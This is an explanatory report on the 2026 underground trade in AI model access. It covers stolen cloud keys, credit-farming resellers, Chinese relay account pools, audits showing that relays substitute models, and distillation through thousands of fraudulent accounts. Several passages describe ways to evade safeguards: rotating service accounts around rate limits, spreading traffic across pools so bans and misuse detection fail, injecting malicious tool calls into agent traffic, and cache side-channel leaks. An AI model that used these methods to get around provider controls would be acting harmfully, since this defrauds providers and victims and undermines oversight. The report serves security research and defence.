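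Business Standard's *LLMJacking* (2026) describes a similar case that the American security company CrowdStrike investigated in May 2026. The intruder had a long-lived key to a cloud identity but could not use the AI models with it. After obtaining temporary credentials and greater permissions, the intruder completed the steps required for model access. The account then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, about 1,700 a second, before the provider's limits slowed it down.

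CrowdStrike thought many of these requests came from a reseller's customers. They varied in length and went to several models in several regions, as requests from many unrelated people would. Small test requests also came from the account, to check that the service was available. If CrowdStrike is right, the reseller already had customers and directed their traffic to the account once it became available, which would explain why losses mount within minutes of a break-in.

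Brucato's 2024 estimate of $46,000 a day assumed that the provider's rate limit would cap the loss. Intruders have since found ways around such limits. Google's researchers describe one who signed victims up for pay-as-you-go contracts and chose expensive models. This intruder avoided the limits by repeatedly creating and deleting short-lived service accounts, which makes limits on each identity largely ineffective. The intruder also checked the victim's billing page to see how much the activity had cost.

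Some intruders don't resell the access. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a case from an earlier Google report, of September 8, in which an intruder entered a company's Google Cloud account with a GitHub access token that a developer had exposed. The intruder turned on Gemini Enterprise, requested more specialized processors, and ran their own AI system using the company's data. CrowdStrike has also described "cost harvesting," in which attackers use AI services heavily just to increase the victim's costs. A victim could not easily distinguish this from resale by looking only at the bill.

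Victims often notice late because of how providers charge. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that many AI providers do not limit how many tokens an account can use, to avoid interrupting customers whose needs vary, and send the bill later. A thief can therefore also use an account without a limit before the victim sees the bill.

### What a $60 unlimited plan implies

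Google's clearest example of a mixer is Jet Night, a service that charged subscribers about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it presented as the newest and strongest models. According to Help Net Security, a comparable legitimate subscription would cost between $100 and $250. An intruder who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, and the company that owned the keys faced nearly $1 million in charges.

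These figures work out to about 17 calls a second, each costing the victim nearly $2. At the average price in Brucato's calculation for Claude 2, $2 bought 125,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Current prices differ, but many of the calls probably contained long documents or large amounts of code, as calls from AI coding tools often do.

A reseller paying the normal price would spend a subscriber's whole $60 on about 30 such calls. Covering the charges from those eight hours would take a month's fees from more than 16,000 subscribers. An honest reseller could survive a few heavy users if most subscribers used very little, but it would need some way to restrain the heavy users, and Jet Night advertised a plan without limits. Google's researchers therefore believe that the service could make a profit only with stolen keys.

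A low price alone does not prove that a reseller uses stolen keys. The reseller might instead split flat-fee subscriptions among many buyers, use accounts with free credits, or answer with a cheaper model than the one it advertised. In Jet Night's case, other evidence confirmed the suspicion raised by its low price. Google had traced stolen keys to the service. Jet Night had also announced several outages on its Telegram channel, which Google thinks probably occurred when victims discovered the theft and disabled their keys.

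TechRadar's article on Google's report refers to bills of $100,000 within minutes, but Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes the researchers as saying "in a single day". The researchers also predicted that criminals will increasingly prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking, because resale turns stolen computing into money quickly. The forecast is plausible, but it comes from a company that sells both cloud services and security.

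### Access built on free credits

Some resellers offer cheap access without using a victim's key. In August 2026 the login-software company Okta published a study of a service called Poison Claude, which sold access to Anthropic's models for 5% to 15% of the official price per token. It also offered flat monthly plans that limited the number of requests but not the tokens in each. The sellers said on their website that they bought cloud accounts that came with free promotional credits, pooled them, and sent each customer's request through one of the accounts.

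As of July 3, AWS was offering new customers $100 in credits usable on AI models, and another $100 for completing certain activities. At Poison Claude's prices, its customers would pay $5 to $15 to use up a $100 credit, so the business could make a profit only if the operators got each account for less than that. Okta thinks the operators probably relied on fraudulent registrations. The sellers' explanation fits the AWS offer and the low price, but Okta did not see inside the accounts, and a seller of stolen keys would have good reason to tell customers a more innocent story.

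Okta found better evidence of the number of users on a status page that the operators had left open to anyone. The page listed 881 users, 872 of them "active". Since that is 99% of the users, "active" seems to have meant only that an account was open, not that somebody had used it recently. The figure is still more useful than a number in an advertisement, since the operators apparently did not intend outsiders to see it.

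If the account holder is the seller, no customer gets an unexpected bill and reports a theft. AWS bears the cost, having given away the credits to attract real customers. The usual records are also limited. Okta writes that Poison Claude passed prompts to Anthropic, but on Bedrock AWS receives them, and AWS retains nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models on offer. The relay's operators may therefore have had the only complete copy of what their users wrote. Okta warns that such operators could leak or sell this material, or use it to train other models.

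A second service that Okta examined claimed to use credits for startups, which are much larger. Google offers up to $350,000 to some AI startups, and Anthropic offers $25,000 to $100,000. The service's documentation included a sample answer with an identifier typical of Google's cloud, but none of the answers in Okta's tests had it. The sample is evidence that the service had used Google's cloud at some point, but not that it still did.

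The supply of accounts depends on mass registration. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a company that offered free trials of its AI video service. Over one month this year, Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from only 251 internet addresses. Many used disposable email addresses, and Okta considers it highly probable that some came from people in China, where the provider did not offer the service. The number of accounts created was presumably smaller, since attempts can fail.

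Okta reported the services to Anthropic, Cloudflare, AWS and Google. Cloudflare, which carried the traffic for Poison Claude's website, placed a phishing warning in front of the site's main address. As of July 16, it had declined to act against another address that the service used. Closing a seller's website stops sales there but leaves its accounts open, because only the cloud provider can close them.

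### Prices and sellers' claims

Advertised prices are among the few figures that outsiders can collect across the whole market, but they do not show whether buyers received the advertised model or where the access came from.

| Offer | Advertised price | Official price | Evidence about the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace in Operation Bizarre Bazaar | 40–60% off | Varies by model | Decoys recorded tests of open servers; source of the commercial models unknown |
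| Jet Night, unlimited plan | About $60 a month | $100–250 a month for a comparable plan | Investigators traced stolen keys to the service |
| Poison Claude, by the token | 5–15% of the official price | Varies by model | The seller's statement about free credits, which fits offers from AWS |
| Reseller of GLM, a Chinese open-weight model | $0.053 per million input tokens | $1.12 | None published |
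| Underground offers for Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models | Up to 97% off | Up to $200 a month for one person's top plan | Not specified |

The 97% discount figure comes from Google's researchers, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian news site's summary of a *Financial Times* article. At that rate, a $200 subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise "guaranteed access", meaning that they will replace an account for free if the provider closes it. Only a seller who can replace accounts cheaply can afford this promise, which also shows that sellers expect providers to close accounts.

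Despite these low prices, Google found that the average price of AI accounts on underground forums had more than doubled in 2026. The two figures probably describe different goods, since a discount compares an offer with the official price, while the average covers whole accounts of every type. Collier said that forum buyers pay little for a private person's account but much more for a company's, so the average would rise if sellers offered more company accounts, even if the price of each type stayed the same. Higher demand may also explain part of the increase, as Google saw many more people looking to buy access, especially to Claude, Gemini and AI coding tools.

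Buyers have little protection against false claims. Okta contacted a seller who asked $40 for a "created" account on the AI video service and claimed it was safer than a hacked one because no real owner would complain. The seller also falsely said the account would become a paid membership after the free trial. The forum BreachForums had already banned the same seller for cheating customers. In February 2026, Google described a criminal AI service called Xanthorox, which was sold as an independent model but ran on jailbroken commercial models and freely available tools.

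### Criminals who leave hosted models

Bitsight, a company that assesses security risks, followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February through August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* describes one seller from the study who offers a tool that automatically searches other people's systems for weaknesses. The buyer supplies stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys and sets a spending limit, and the tool uses the keys to send its requests. The company that leaked the key then pays for an attack on somebody else, and the AI provider's records show the requests under that company's account.

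The seller claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify this, since the numbers came from the seller's dashboard. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate, and expects criminals to start selling stolen keys specifically for this use. Neither the argument nor the prediction is evidence that the tool has caused any break-ins.

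Discussion of jailbreaking grew by about three quarters over the period and remained the most common topic. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek also rose sharply, and Bitsight says the more skilled criminals are moving to them. A criminal can download such a model and run it on a rented server, where no AI provider reads requests, keeps logs or closes accounts. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank these models by how readily they comply with harmful requests, and some alter a model to remove its safety training.

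For these criminals, a stolen key may stop working at any moment, and the provider may record what they ask. Some also worry, with reason, about the resellers. Earlier this year, a breach of the criminal chatbot WormGPT exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users. Running an open-weight model avoids these problems, but the criminal must pay for the computing or steal it, and cannot get the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google this way.

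The GLM reseller's price suggests that some of the computing is stolen too. Anyone may copy the model for free, but running it requires expensive processors, and the reseller charged about 5% of the official price of $1.12 per million input tokens. It may have used hijacked servers like those Bizarre Bazaar's scanners were looking for, stolen keys to the official service, or free credits. Nobody has published evidence showing which.

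Bitsight's counts measure discussion, which is an imperfect guide to what people do. Over the same months, ransomware discussion on the forums fell by 49%, which Bitsight thinks is partly due to police takedowns and moves to private channels. Skilled criminals may also be the most likely to stop discussing their methods in places researchers can read. If the shift to open-weight models is real, shutting down stolen accounts will mostly stop people who want cheap access or lack the skill to run a model themselves, and will have less effect on the most capable attackers.

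## Regional bans and the relay market, from September 2025

Many relay customers are ordinary programmers, researchers and small companies in places where the model developers do not sell access. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as services with no official availability in mainland China. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that users in Russia and Iran also have no direct access to OpenAI's API. These customers could often afford some or all of the official price but have no official seller to buy from.

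### Bans on places and on owners

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May, describes how Chinese developers reach Claude despite Anthropic's block on China. The article draws on public discussions and informal conversations. It uses Anthropic as its example because the company blocks China more strictly than its rivals do and because Chinese programmers like its models. To register, a customer needs a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also asked selected users for a photo ID and a live selfie.

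On September 5, 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on using Claude in unsupported regions to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions, wherever the company itself operates. Until then, a Chinese group could sign up through a subsidiary in Singapore. As Qian words the rule, it counts only owners that are companies, so it would not cover a London firm owned entirely by a Chinese citizen.

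Ownership is harder to check than location. An internet address and a bank card roughly show where a customer is, but finding the owner may mean tracing several holding companies through registers in different countries, some of them not public. The rule therefore works best on large companies with lawyers, which will usually declare their owners. It does little to stop a programmer in Shanghai who buys from a relay, because they never open an Anthropic account.

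The Chinese government does not try very hard to stop the trade. Its rules require AI services to register and undergo a security assessment, so an unregistered relay is illegal, but most small ones escape punishment. Qian says the risk grows with the size of the business, which may be one reason there are so many small relays.

The bans explain why the market exists in China, but not its low prices. Smuggled goods usually cost more than the same goods sold legally, whereas relayed access to Claude typically costs 70% to 90% less than Anthropic charges. Relays also serve people who could buy directly. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found 20 relays with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal and served customers in the United States. Ten of them charged the official price or more, so their buyers were presumably paying for convenience, such as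 one account for several developers' models. If Anthropic opened its service to China, the expensive relays there would lose their main selling point, but the cheap ones would not.

### How the trade divides its work

Chinese developers call a relay a "transfer station". Its server is outside mainland China and forwards each request so that it appears to come from the server's location. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and needs neither a foreign bank card nor software for getting past China's internet controls.

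*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard 2026), published on June 28, described the suppliers behind these relays. Lenhard had worked as an engineer on an AI gateway that people constantly abused, and followed the abuse to a Chinese forum where relay operators discussed their methods. The article became widely known in July, when the programmer Simon Willison linked to it in a post with the same title, which identified one forum thread as its principal source (Willison 2026).

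The supply chain starts with merchants who register accounts in bulk or sell virtual credit cards that pass American and European billing checks. Qian also lists services that supply foreign phone numbers for sign-up, and programmers who study Anthropic's software to notice when its checks change. These merchants sell to account pools, which combine dozens or hundreds of accounts. The relay is mostly a retailer. It sells a pool's access through a Chinese-language website, sends invoices, answers complaints in WeChat groups and competes on price. Its customers include individual developers, small and medium-sized software companies, and smaller resellers who repackage the access and sell it on the shopping site Taobao. Some larger buyers use the access to collect outputs for training other models.

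Few participants run the whole chain. Lenhard treats pools and relays as separate layers but says many operators run both, while Qian describes a single business in the middle. In both accounts, the merchants at the top deal with the relay's owner and never with its customers, so the difference has little practical effect.

Lenhard found that nearly every relay ran on one of two open-source programs, One API and its offshoot New API. Both are gateways with lawful uses, and New API adds features for selling access, such as self-service payment. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of one packaged version of New API. Many of the people who download it probably work for ordinary companies, so the figure doesn't measure abuse.

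Nobody has measured the size of the trade. Lenhard tracks 49 relays. skybrian's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* quotes a passage from the article that puts traffic to the ten busiest at 3.6 million visits a month, but these are website visits, and one customer may make dozens. The same passage mentions a directory of relays that holds a daily lottery for API keys and uses the latest Bitcoin block to prove that the draw is fair. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites one occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its about 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

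The forum's own figures are weaker evidence. Lenhard quotes a user who claimed 20 terabytes of traffic on the first day of business. At about four bytes a token, that much plain text would be five trillion tokens, worth millions of dollars at almost any official price. Either the user was exaggerating or most of the traffic was not customers' text. The claims that resellers and distillers have made millions come from the same user.

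### Why a pool survives bans

A provider can limit or close an account that sends requests around the clock, or far more requests than one person could write. Account pooling hides such use by spreading many users' requests over many accounts. If 1,000 people share 200 accounts instead of one, each account carries the work of five people, which could pass for one busy programmer running several AI agents.

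*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) reports that the customer's software holds only a credential issued by the relay, which works nowhere else. The relay replaces it with the credential of an account in its pool, much as the reverse proxies of 2023 did, and the provider never receives anything that identifies the customer.

The customer may not notice when the provider closes an account, because the pool's software sends the next request through another. A pool of 200 accounts loses 0.5% of its capacity. Qian says that operators can replace a banned relay within hours because the merchants who supply accounts and the customers who want them are still there.

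Closing accounts still costs the operators money, but the amount depends on the kind of account. If a relay buys a $200 monthly subscription and can draw $2,000 of usage from it at official per-token prices, each dollar of usage costs it 10 cents. If Anthropic closes the account after a week, the relay has drawn less than $500, so each dollar has cost it more than 40 cents. It would then lose money at the usual Chinese price of one yuan (about 14 cents) per dollar of usage. But an account that holds only a few dollars of free credit may be empty within minutes, so closing it a day later achieves nothing. Speed therefore matters most against accounts that the operators have paid for, and the way to stop free-credit accounts is to make them harder to open.

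Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* similarly concludes from Lenhard's advice to companies that any extra trouble or expense pushes relays toward an easier target, because they depend on getting tokens for almost nothing. Lenhard expects them to target companies that build products on the models, because Anthropic and other developers are tightening their identity checks.

### What 425 yuan bought

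Lenhard's main example of a low price is a package that offered the equivalent of $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, the buyer paid about $61:

425 yuan ÷ 7 = $60.71

$60.71 ÷ $3,333 = 0.018

So one dollar bought about $55 of credit, a discount of about 98%.

The article gives a different result, "roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent", and skybrian's excerpt repeats it. Dividing 425 by 3,333 gives 0.13, so the calculation seems to use the unconverted price in yuan. The ratio is also inverted, since a customer who got 13 cents of usage for a dollar would pay almost eight times the official price. Lenhard's ranking of relays supports the lower figure. The median discounts of the ten cheapest relays range from 94.1% to 97.8%, close to the package's 98%, while paying 13 cents per dollar of usage would be a discount of only 87%.

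The incorrect figure of 13 cents happens to be close to the usual price Qian gives, one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens. The package in Lenhard's example cost about an eighth of that, so the figure is roughly right for an ordinary relay but far too high for the cheapest.

Advertised credit can also buy less usage than it appears to. For each request, relay software deducts the official cost times a multiplier that the operator sets from the customer's balance, so a high multiplier can quickly use up a package that looks generous. The relay also reports how many tokens each request used, and the customer has no official bill to check that number against.

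### Where the discount comes from

Chinese developers describe the business as "one fish, three meals", meaning that an operator earns from the same customer in three ways: by selling access bought cheaply, by delivering less than the customer ordered, and by selling the customer's conversations. Researchers have documented much of the first and some of the second, but the third remains unproven.

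Free credit is the simplest source of supply. Anthropic gives new API accounts $5, according to Qian, and merchants register accounts in bulk to collect it. Sold at one yuan per dollar, $5 of credit brings in about 70 cents, so the account, including its phone number, must cost less than that for the merchant to profit. At the price of Lenhard's package, it brings in 9 cents. Larger credits, such as the AWS credits that the sellers of Poison Claude said they relied on, allow a larger margin.

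Subscriptions can supply much more. Anthropic's most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month, and a relay divides one plan among several customers by giving each an hourly token quota. The relay can profit because the flat fee is lower than the price of the same usage by the token. To break even selling at 14 cents on the dollar, it must draw about $1,400 of usage from the plan each month. At two cents it would need $10,000 or more, which would be difficult if the plan has any effective cap. Some relays also resell other account holders' unused quota or buy through discounts meant for companies and universities.

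Payment fraud costs the operator even less. Lenhard describes accounts funded with stolen cards, and others whose owners use the service and then ask the card company to reverse the payment. Hackaday also describes accounts billed at the end of the month that have no working card when the bill arrives. In each case, the provider has already supplied the computing power, and when the card is stolen, the cardholder has to dispute the charge. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from fraudulent cards.

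Pools also take access from companies that build on the models. Much of the forum's discussion concerns coding tools such as Kiro and Antigravity, and operators learn to imitate the connection these tools make to a model. Other operators send traffic through unprotected customer-service chatbots, which attackers also looked for on Pillar's decoys. The company behind the tool or chatbot pays for the usage. Willison, who writes software that uses these models, says he has become more cautious about putting his own applications online because there are buyers for such access.

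Relays can also profit by substituting a cheaper model. A customer who asks for Claude Opus may get an answer from a smaller Claude model or a Chinese open-weight model, labeled as Opus. The customer may not notice on simple tasks. Programmers complain that some relays' answers seem "dumbed-down", but they have no reliable way to prove a substitution because the official model also sometimes answers badly.

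A relay can also charge for more tokens, sometimes unintentionally. Providers store the processed beginning of a long conversation in a cache and charge much less when the next request reuses it. If a relay moves the conversation to another account, that account has no stored copy, and the customer pays the full rate for the same text again. A programmer using an AI agent may send the same files dozens of times, so losing the cache can cancel much of the relay's discount. Outsiders cannot tell whether a relay rotates accounts to avoid bans or to sell more tokens.

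The third possible source of profit is the logs. A relay receives whole conversations, and those from coding agents contain real engineering problems, the model's attempts at them and the user's corrections, which would be useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers told Qian, or wrote publicly, that relays use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian also found datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, with no clear origin, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. But the datasets might have come from someone's own paid account, nobody has publicly identified a sale, a price or a buyer, and Qian writes that systematic selling "remains unverified". DeepLearning.AI's article reports the sales as fact in its summary of the trade, but later warns that Qian's report relies mostly on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

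Low prices are poor evidence that relay operators sell logs, though they may well do so. Qian argues that operators need to sell logs to offer access at 5% or 10% of the official price. But a heavily used subscription could support a price near 10%, and accounts that somebody else pays for could support almost any price.

### The audit of "shadow APIs"

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA research center in Germany, tested whether relays deliver the models they advertise. They use the term "shadow API" for a service that uses its own credentials to sell indirect access to commercial models in places where the developer does not sell it, and that does not document where it sends requests.

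The researchers looked for these services in code published with academic papers. They collected 2,113 papers with public code from two major AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that called language models over the internet. Of these, 21 used at least one shadow API. Searching GitHub for the same addresses led them to more papers and services, for a total of 17 services and 187 papers. Conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the papers after peer review. Most of the papers' authors were at institutions in China and other places with restricted access. The search could find only services whose addresses appeared in published code, so 17 is a minimum.

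Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four have since shut down. Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular services and sent the same questions to the official services. They repeated every experiment three times.

The most quoted result is from MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official service and about 37.00% through the three relays. On a legal test, the relays scored 40 to 43 points below the official service. Other results were much better. For example, one relay trailed the official models by an average of only 2.64% on mathematics and science.

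Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting tool to identify the models behind the relays. The tool sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. It identified a different model from the one advertised in 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%). In three more, it identified the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. In tests on relays that the researchers built themselves, the tool wrongly flagged an honest relay 3% of the time and missed a substitute model 5% of the time.

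Some of these 11 cases look like cheating, such as a service that sold GPT-4o mini but returned answers like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. In four others, the tool matched the answers to a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A dishonest seller would have little reason to make that swap, so the tool may confuse closely related models. Two services that sold GPT-5 appeared to use GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on difficult competition mathematics. A model of that size could hardly have done so well, so the tool had probably detected a difference without identifying its cause.

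The fingerprint of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched on all three services, so the medical score isn't evidence of a swap, although Qian and DeepLearning.AI's article both cite it as an example of widespread model swapping. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays used the real model with its "thinking" reduced or switched off, which would save money but worsen answers to difficult questions. The three services also agreed with the official model on almost the same share of questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. A common supplier might explain this, or a default setting in the software they share. The cause hardly matters to a customer with a medical question, but it matters to anyone using the score to estimate how often relays lie about their models.

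Researchers who test a model's safety through a relay can also reach wrong conclusions. With one jailbreak method, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness while the relays scored about 0.67, so a paper based on the relays would have made the model seem safer than it was.

Price did not predict quality in this audit. Zhang and colleagues say this refutes the idea that expensive relays are more faithful, but 24 combinations from three sellers are too few to refute it. The later study by Wu and colleagues, at Queen's University in Canada, found weak evidence that cheaper relays are less faithful. They selected questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, then sent them to relays and to the official services at about the same time. Answers differed noticeably from the official ones at seven of the ten cheap relays and at two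 of the ten others. If price made no difference, chance would produce a gap like this about 7% of the time.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on 35 relay-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, and seven had switched between passing and failing. A relay that passes once may therefore fail a couple of weeks later, perhaps because its pool now uses a different supplier. Their sample left out relays that took only cryptocurrency or had no English website, so it probably missed most of the Chinese market.

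They also found that, for identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. The balance at one of them showed that the customer paid for the extra tokens. That relay may have sent them, for instance by adding long instructions of its own to each request, or it may have invented them. In either case the charge matched its price list to the cent, so a customer who checked only the price would find nothing wrong. If a relay charges 20% of the official price but adds 60,000 tokens to a request of 10,000, the customer pays for 70,000 tokens at a fifth of the price, which is 40% more than the official bill.

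### What the relay operator can read

Encryption does not protect a request from the relay. The customer's software encrypts the request for the relay, which decrypts it, chooses an account, and encrypts it again for the provider. The relay's operator therefore has the full text of the prompt, the answer and any attached files. Lawful intermediaries that work this way have the same access. The difference is whether the customer knows who the intermediary is and has a contract with it.

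AI agents make access through relays more dangerous. When a coding agent needs to run a command or install a program, the model sends an instruction, known as a tool call, that software on the programmer's computer carries out. The instruction passes through the relay, which could replace it with another. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 such intermediaries, in which nine inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. A relay that copies its customers' keys can supply them to the market for stolen access, and the customers may not suspect it.

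Wu and colleagues found no confirmed insertion of malicious content in 3,332 answers from 20 relays. The test requests were simple and standalone, so they would not have triggered an attack that waits for a long session or a real credential. Four relays returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them, though none did in the second round. If a programmer's software runs such calls automatically, its own settings are the only protection.

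Customers of the same relay may also learn what other customers have sent. Providers separate cached text by account, but a relay may put many customers behind one account, which the provider treats as a single customer. *KeyPooling* (2026) measures where relays lose this separation. If a request costs less because its opening words are already in the cache, the sender can infer that someone on the same account recently sent those words. In one test, the attacker knew that the hidden text consisted of strings from a public list of 2,048 and had cache reports accurate to a single token. It recovered all 192 positions correctly. Ordinary prose would be much harder to guess, but some secrets consist of items from a short list.

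The operator of a relay can read everything, but the provider can no longer tell which requests come from the same person. Anthropic looks for coordinated misuse with a system called Clio, which searches for patterns across conversations and accounts, and once used it to find a network of accounts that produced search-engine spam. Qian argues that somebody planning a serious crime could divide the work into harmless-looking requests and let a pool scatter them over unrelated accounts. The provider would see the relay's internet address and several strangers' accounts. The argument is sound, though Qian gives no case of this happening. A person could also do this by opening a few accounts under false names, so the relay mainly makes the method easier.

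A relay operator could in principle monitor customers for misuse in the provider's place, since it has the full conversation and a payment account for each one. It has no reason to, because reporting a dangerous customer to Anthropic would mean explaining how that person got access to Anthropic's model.

### Resale with permission

Developers allow other companies to sell their models. AWS sells Claude, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure. Zhang and colleagues exclude these services from their definition of a shadow API, along with intermediaries that publish their routes, such as OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many developers' models through one account. OpenRouter handled an estimated 2% of the world's AI tokens in May 2026, according to *KeyPooling*. Such services work much like a relay technically, and their operators can usually read the traffic too, but a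 customer can find out which company runs them, what contract applies and where a request goes.

| Route | Who the buyer contracts with | Account that reaches the model | Who could identify the person typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform, such as Bedrock or Azure | A known cloud company | The buyer's own cloud account | The buyer |
| Intermediary with published routes, such as OpenRouter | A registered company | The intermediary's, or the buyer's own | The buyer |
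| Product that a business builds on a model | The business | The business's own | The business, if it requires a login |
| Chinese relay | Often an unnamed individual | Any account in the pool | The relay, through payment records |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts both allow customers to offer products to their own users but not to resell access. Zhang and colleagues add that OpenAI threatens to suspend accounts that people use or resell from unsupported countries, and that Anthropic disallows sales there. A relay breaks these rules in several ways. A company that charges for a simple chat interface to Claude probably complies with them, provided it serves only permitted countries.

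Neither company can easily check how a customer supervises its own users. The closest thing to an audit is Anthropic's right to ask a customer to verify its identity and use, and a customer can answer truthfully about itself while staying vague about its users. Anthropic presumably asks only when something already looks wrong, so a small business whose users all stay within normal limits might never be asked, whether or not it has checked them.

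The ownership rule depends on the same kind of trust. If a Singapore firm buys Claude through a cloud platform, the platform has the billing relationship and is better placed than Anthropic to ask who owns the firm. If the firm then sells a product built on Claude to other businesses, only the firm can ask who owns those businesses. It might not know the rule exists, or it could deliberately leave the question out of its sign-up form.

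## Fraudulent accounts used to copy models, 2026

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers also covers Chinese companies that train competing models. Unlike most relay customers, these companies have a use for Claude in distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Developers everywhere distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. But Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's output without permission, and OpenAI has a similar rule with some exceptions. A Chinese developer that wants to distill Claude therefore needs accounts that hide who is using them.

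### Why distillation takes so many requests

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher questions or tasks, discards the bad answers, and trains the student to produce answers like the rest. The student improves mostly at the kinds of task the examples cover, so a developer who wants a broadly capable model needs examples from many fields.

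Copying a narrow skill can take only a few thousand answers, which one person could collect with one account. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

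Two other methods use far more requests. One is reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. If Claude scores the attempts, each one requires a request, so 10,000 tasks with 100 attempts each would take a million requests. The other is training on the work of AI agents, which complete long tasks in steps, usually with a separate request for each step. If a programming task takes 30 steps, 100,000 tasks take three million requests.

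A distiller needs a working credential for every request, possibly for weeks, whereas a thief who steals a model's weights only has to copy them once. Relays can sell this continued access because their account pools keep working after bans.

### The February 2026 accusation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 13 million by MiniMax. The total of more than 16 million averages about 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic did not give the dates of the campaigns, so outsiders cannot calculate a daily rate.

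DeepSeek sent the fewest requests, but their content was the clearest evidence of training. In some, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against fixed criteria, the scoring step in reinforcement learning. In others, it had Claude write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. Such reasoning, known as a chain of thought, is valuable for training because it shows a model how to reach a solution. DeepSeek also asked for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

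Anthropic said it had high confidence in each attribution, based on internet addresses, the infrastructure behind the requests, and metadata, meaning information sent with a request other than its text. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior employees. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

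Metadata that points to a researcher is strong evidence of who sent a request, but not of what the researcher did with the answer, since engineers at AI companies also use Claude for ordinary programming. MiniMax's quick switch is weak evidence by itself, because many developers try a new model as soon as it comes out. The content of the requests is better evidence of purpose, because few customers other than companies testing their own AI products need Claude to grade large numbers of answers by a fixed scheme.

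Anthropic also did not explain how it identified individuals behind relays, which replace their customers' credentials with their own. The researchers may have used some accounts directly, or their software may have sent identifying details that the relay passed along. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that operators of such campaigns now strip identifying information from requests, so such details will probably become rarer.

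### Seven developers by September

Anthropic made much larger claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
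| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

Alibaba's campaign was about nine times as large as the three February campaigns combined. It used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competing developers were apparently buying from the same supplier.

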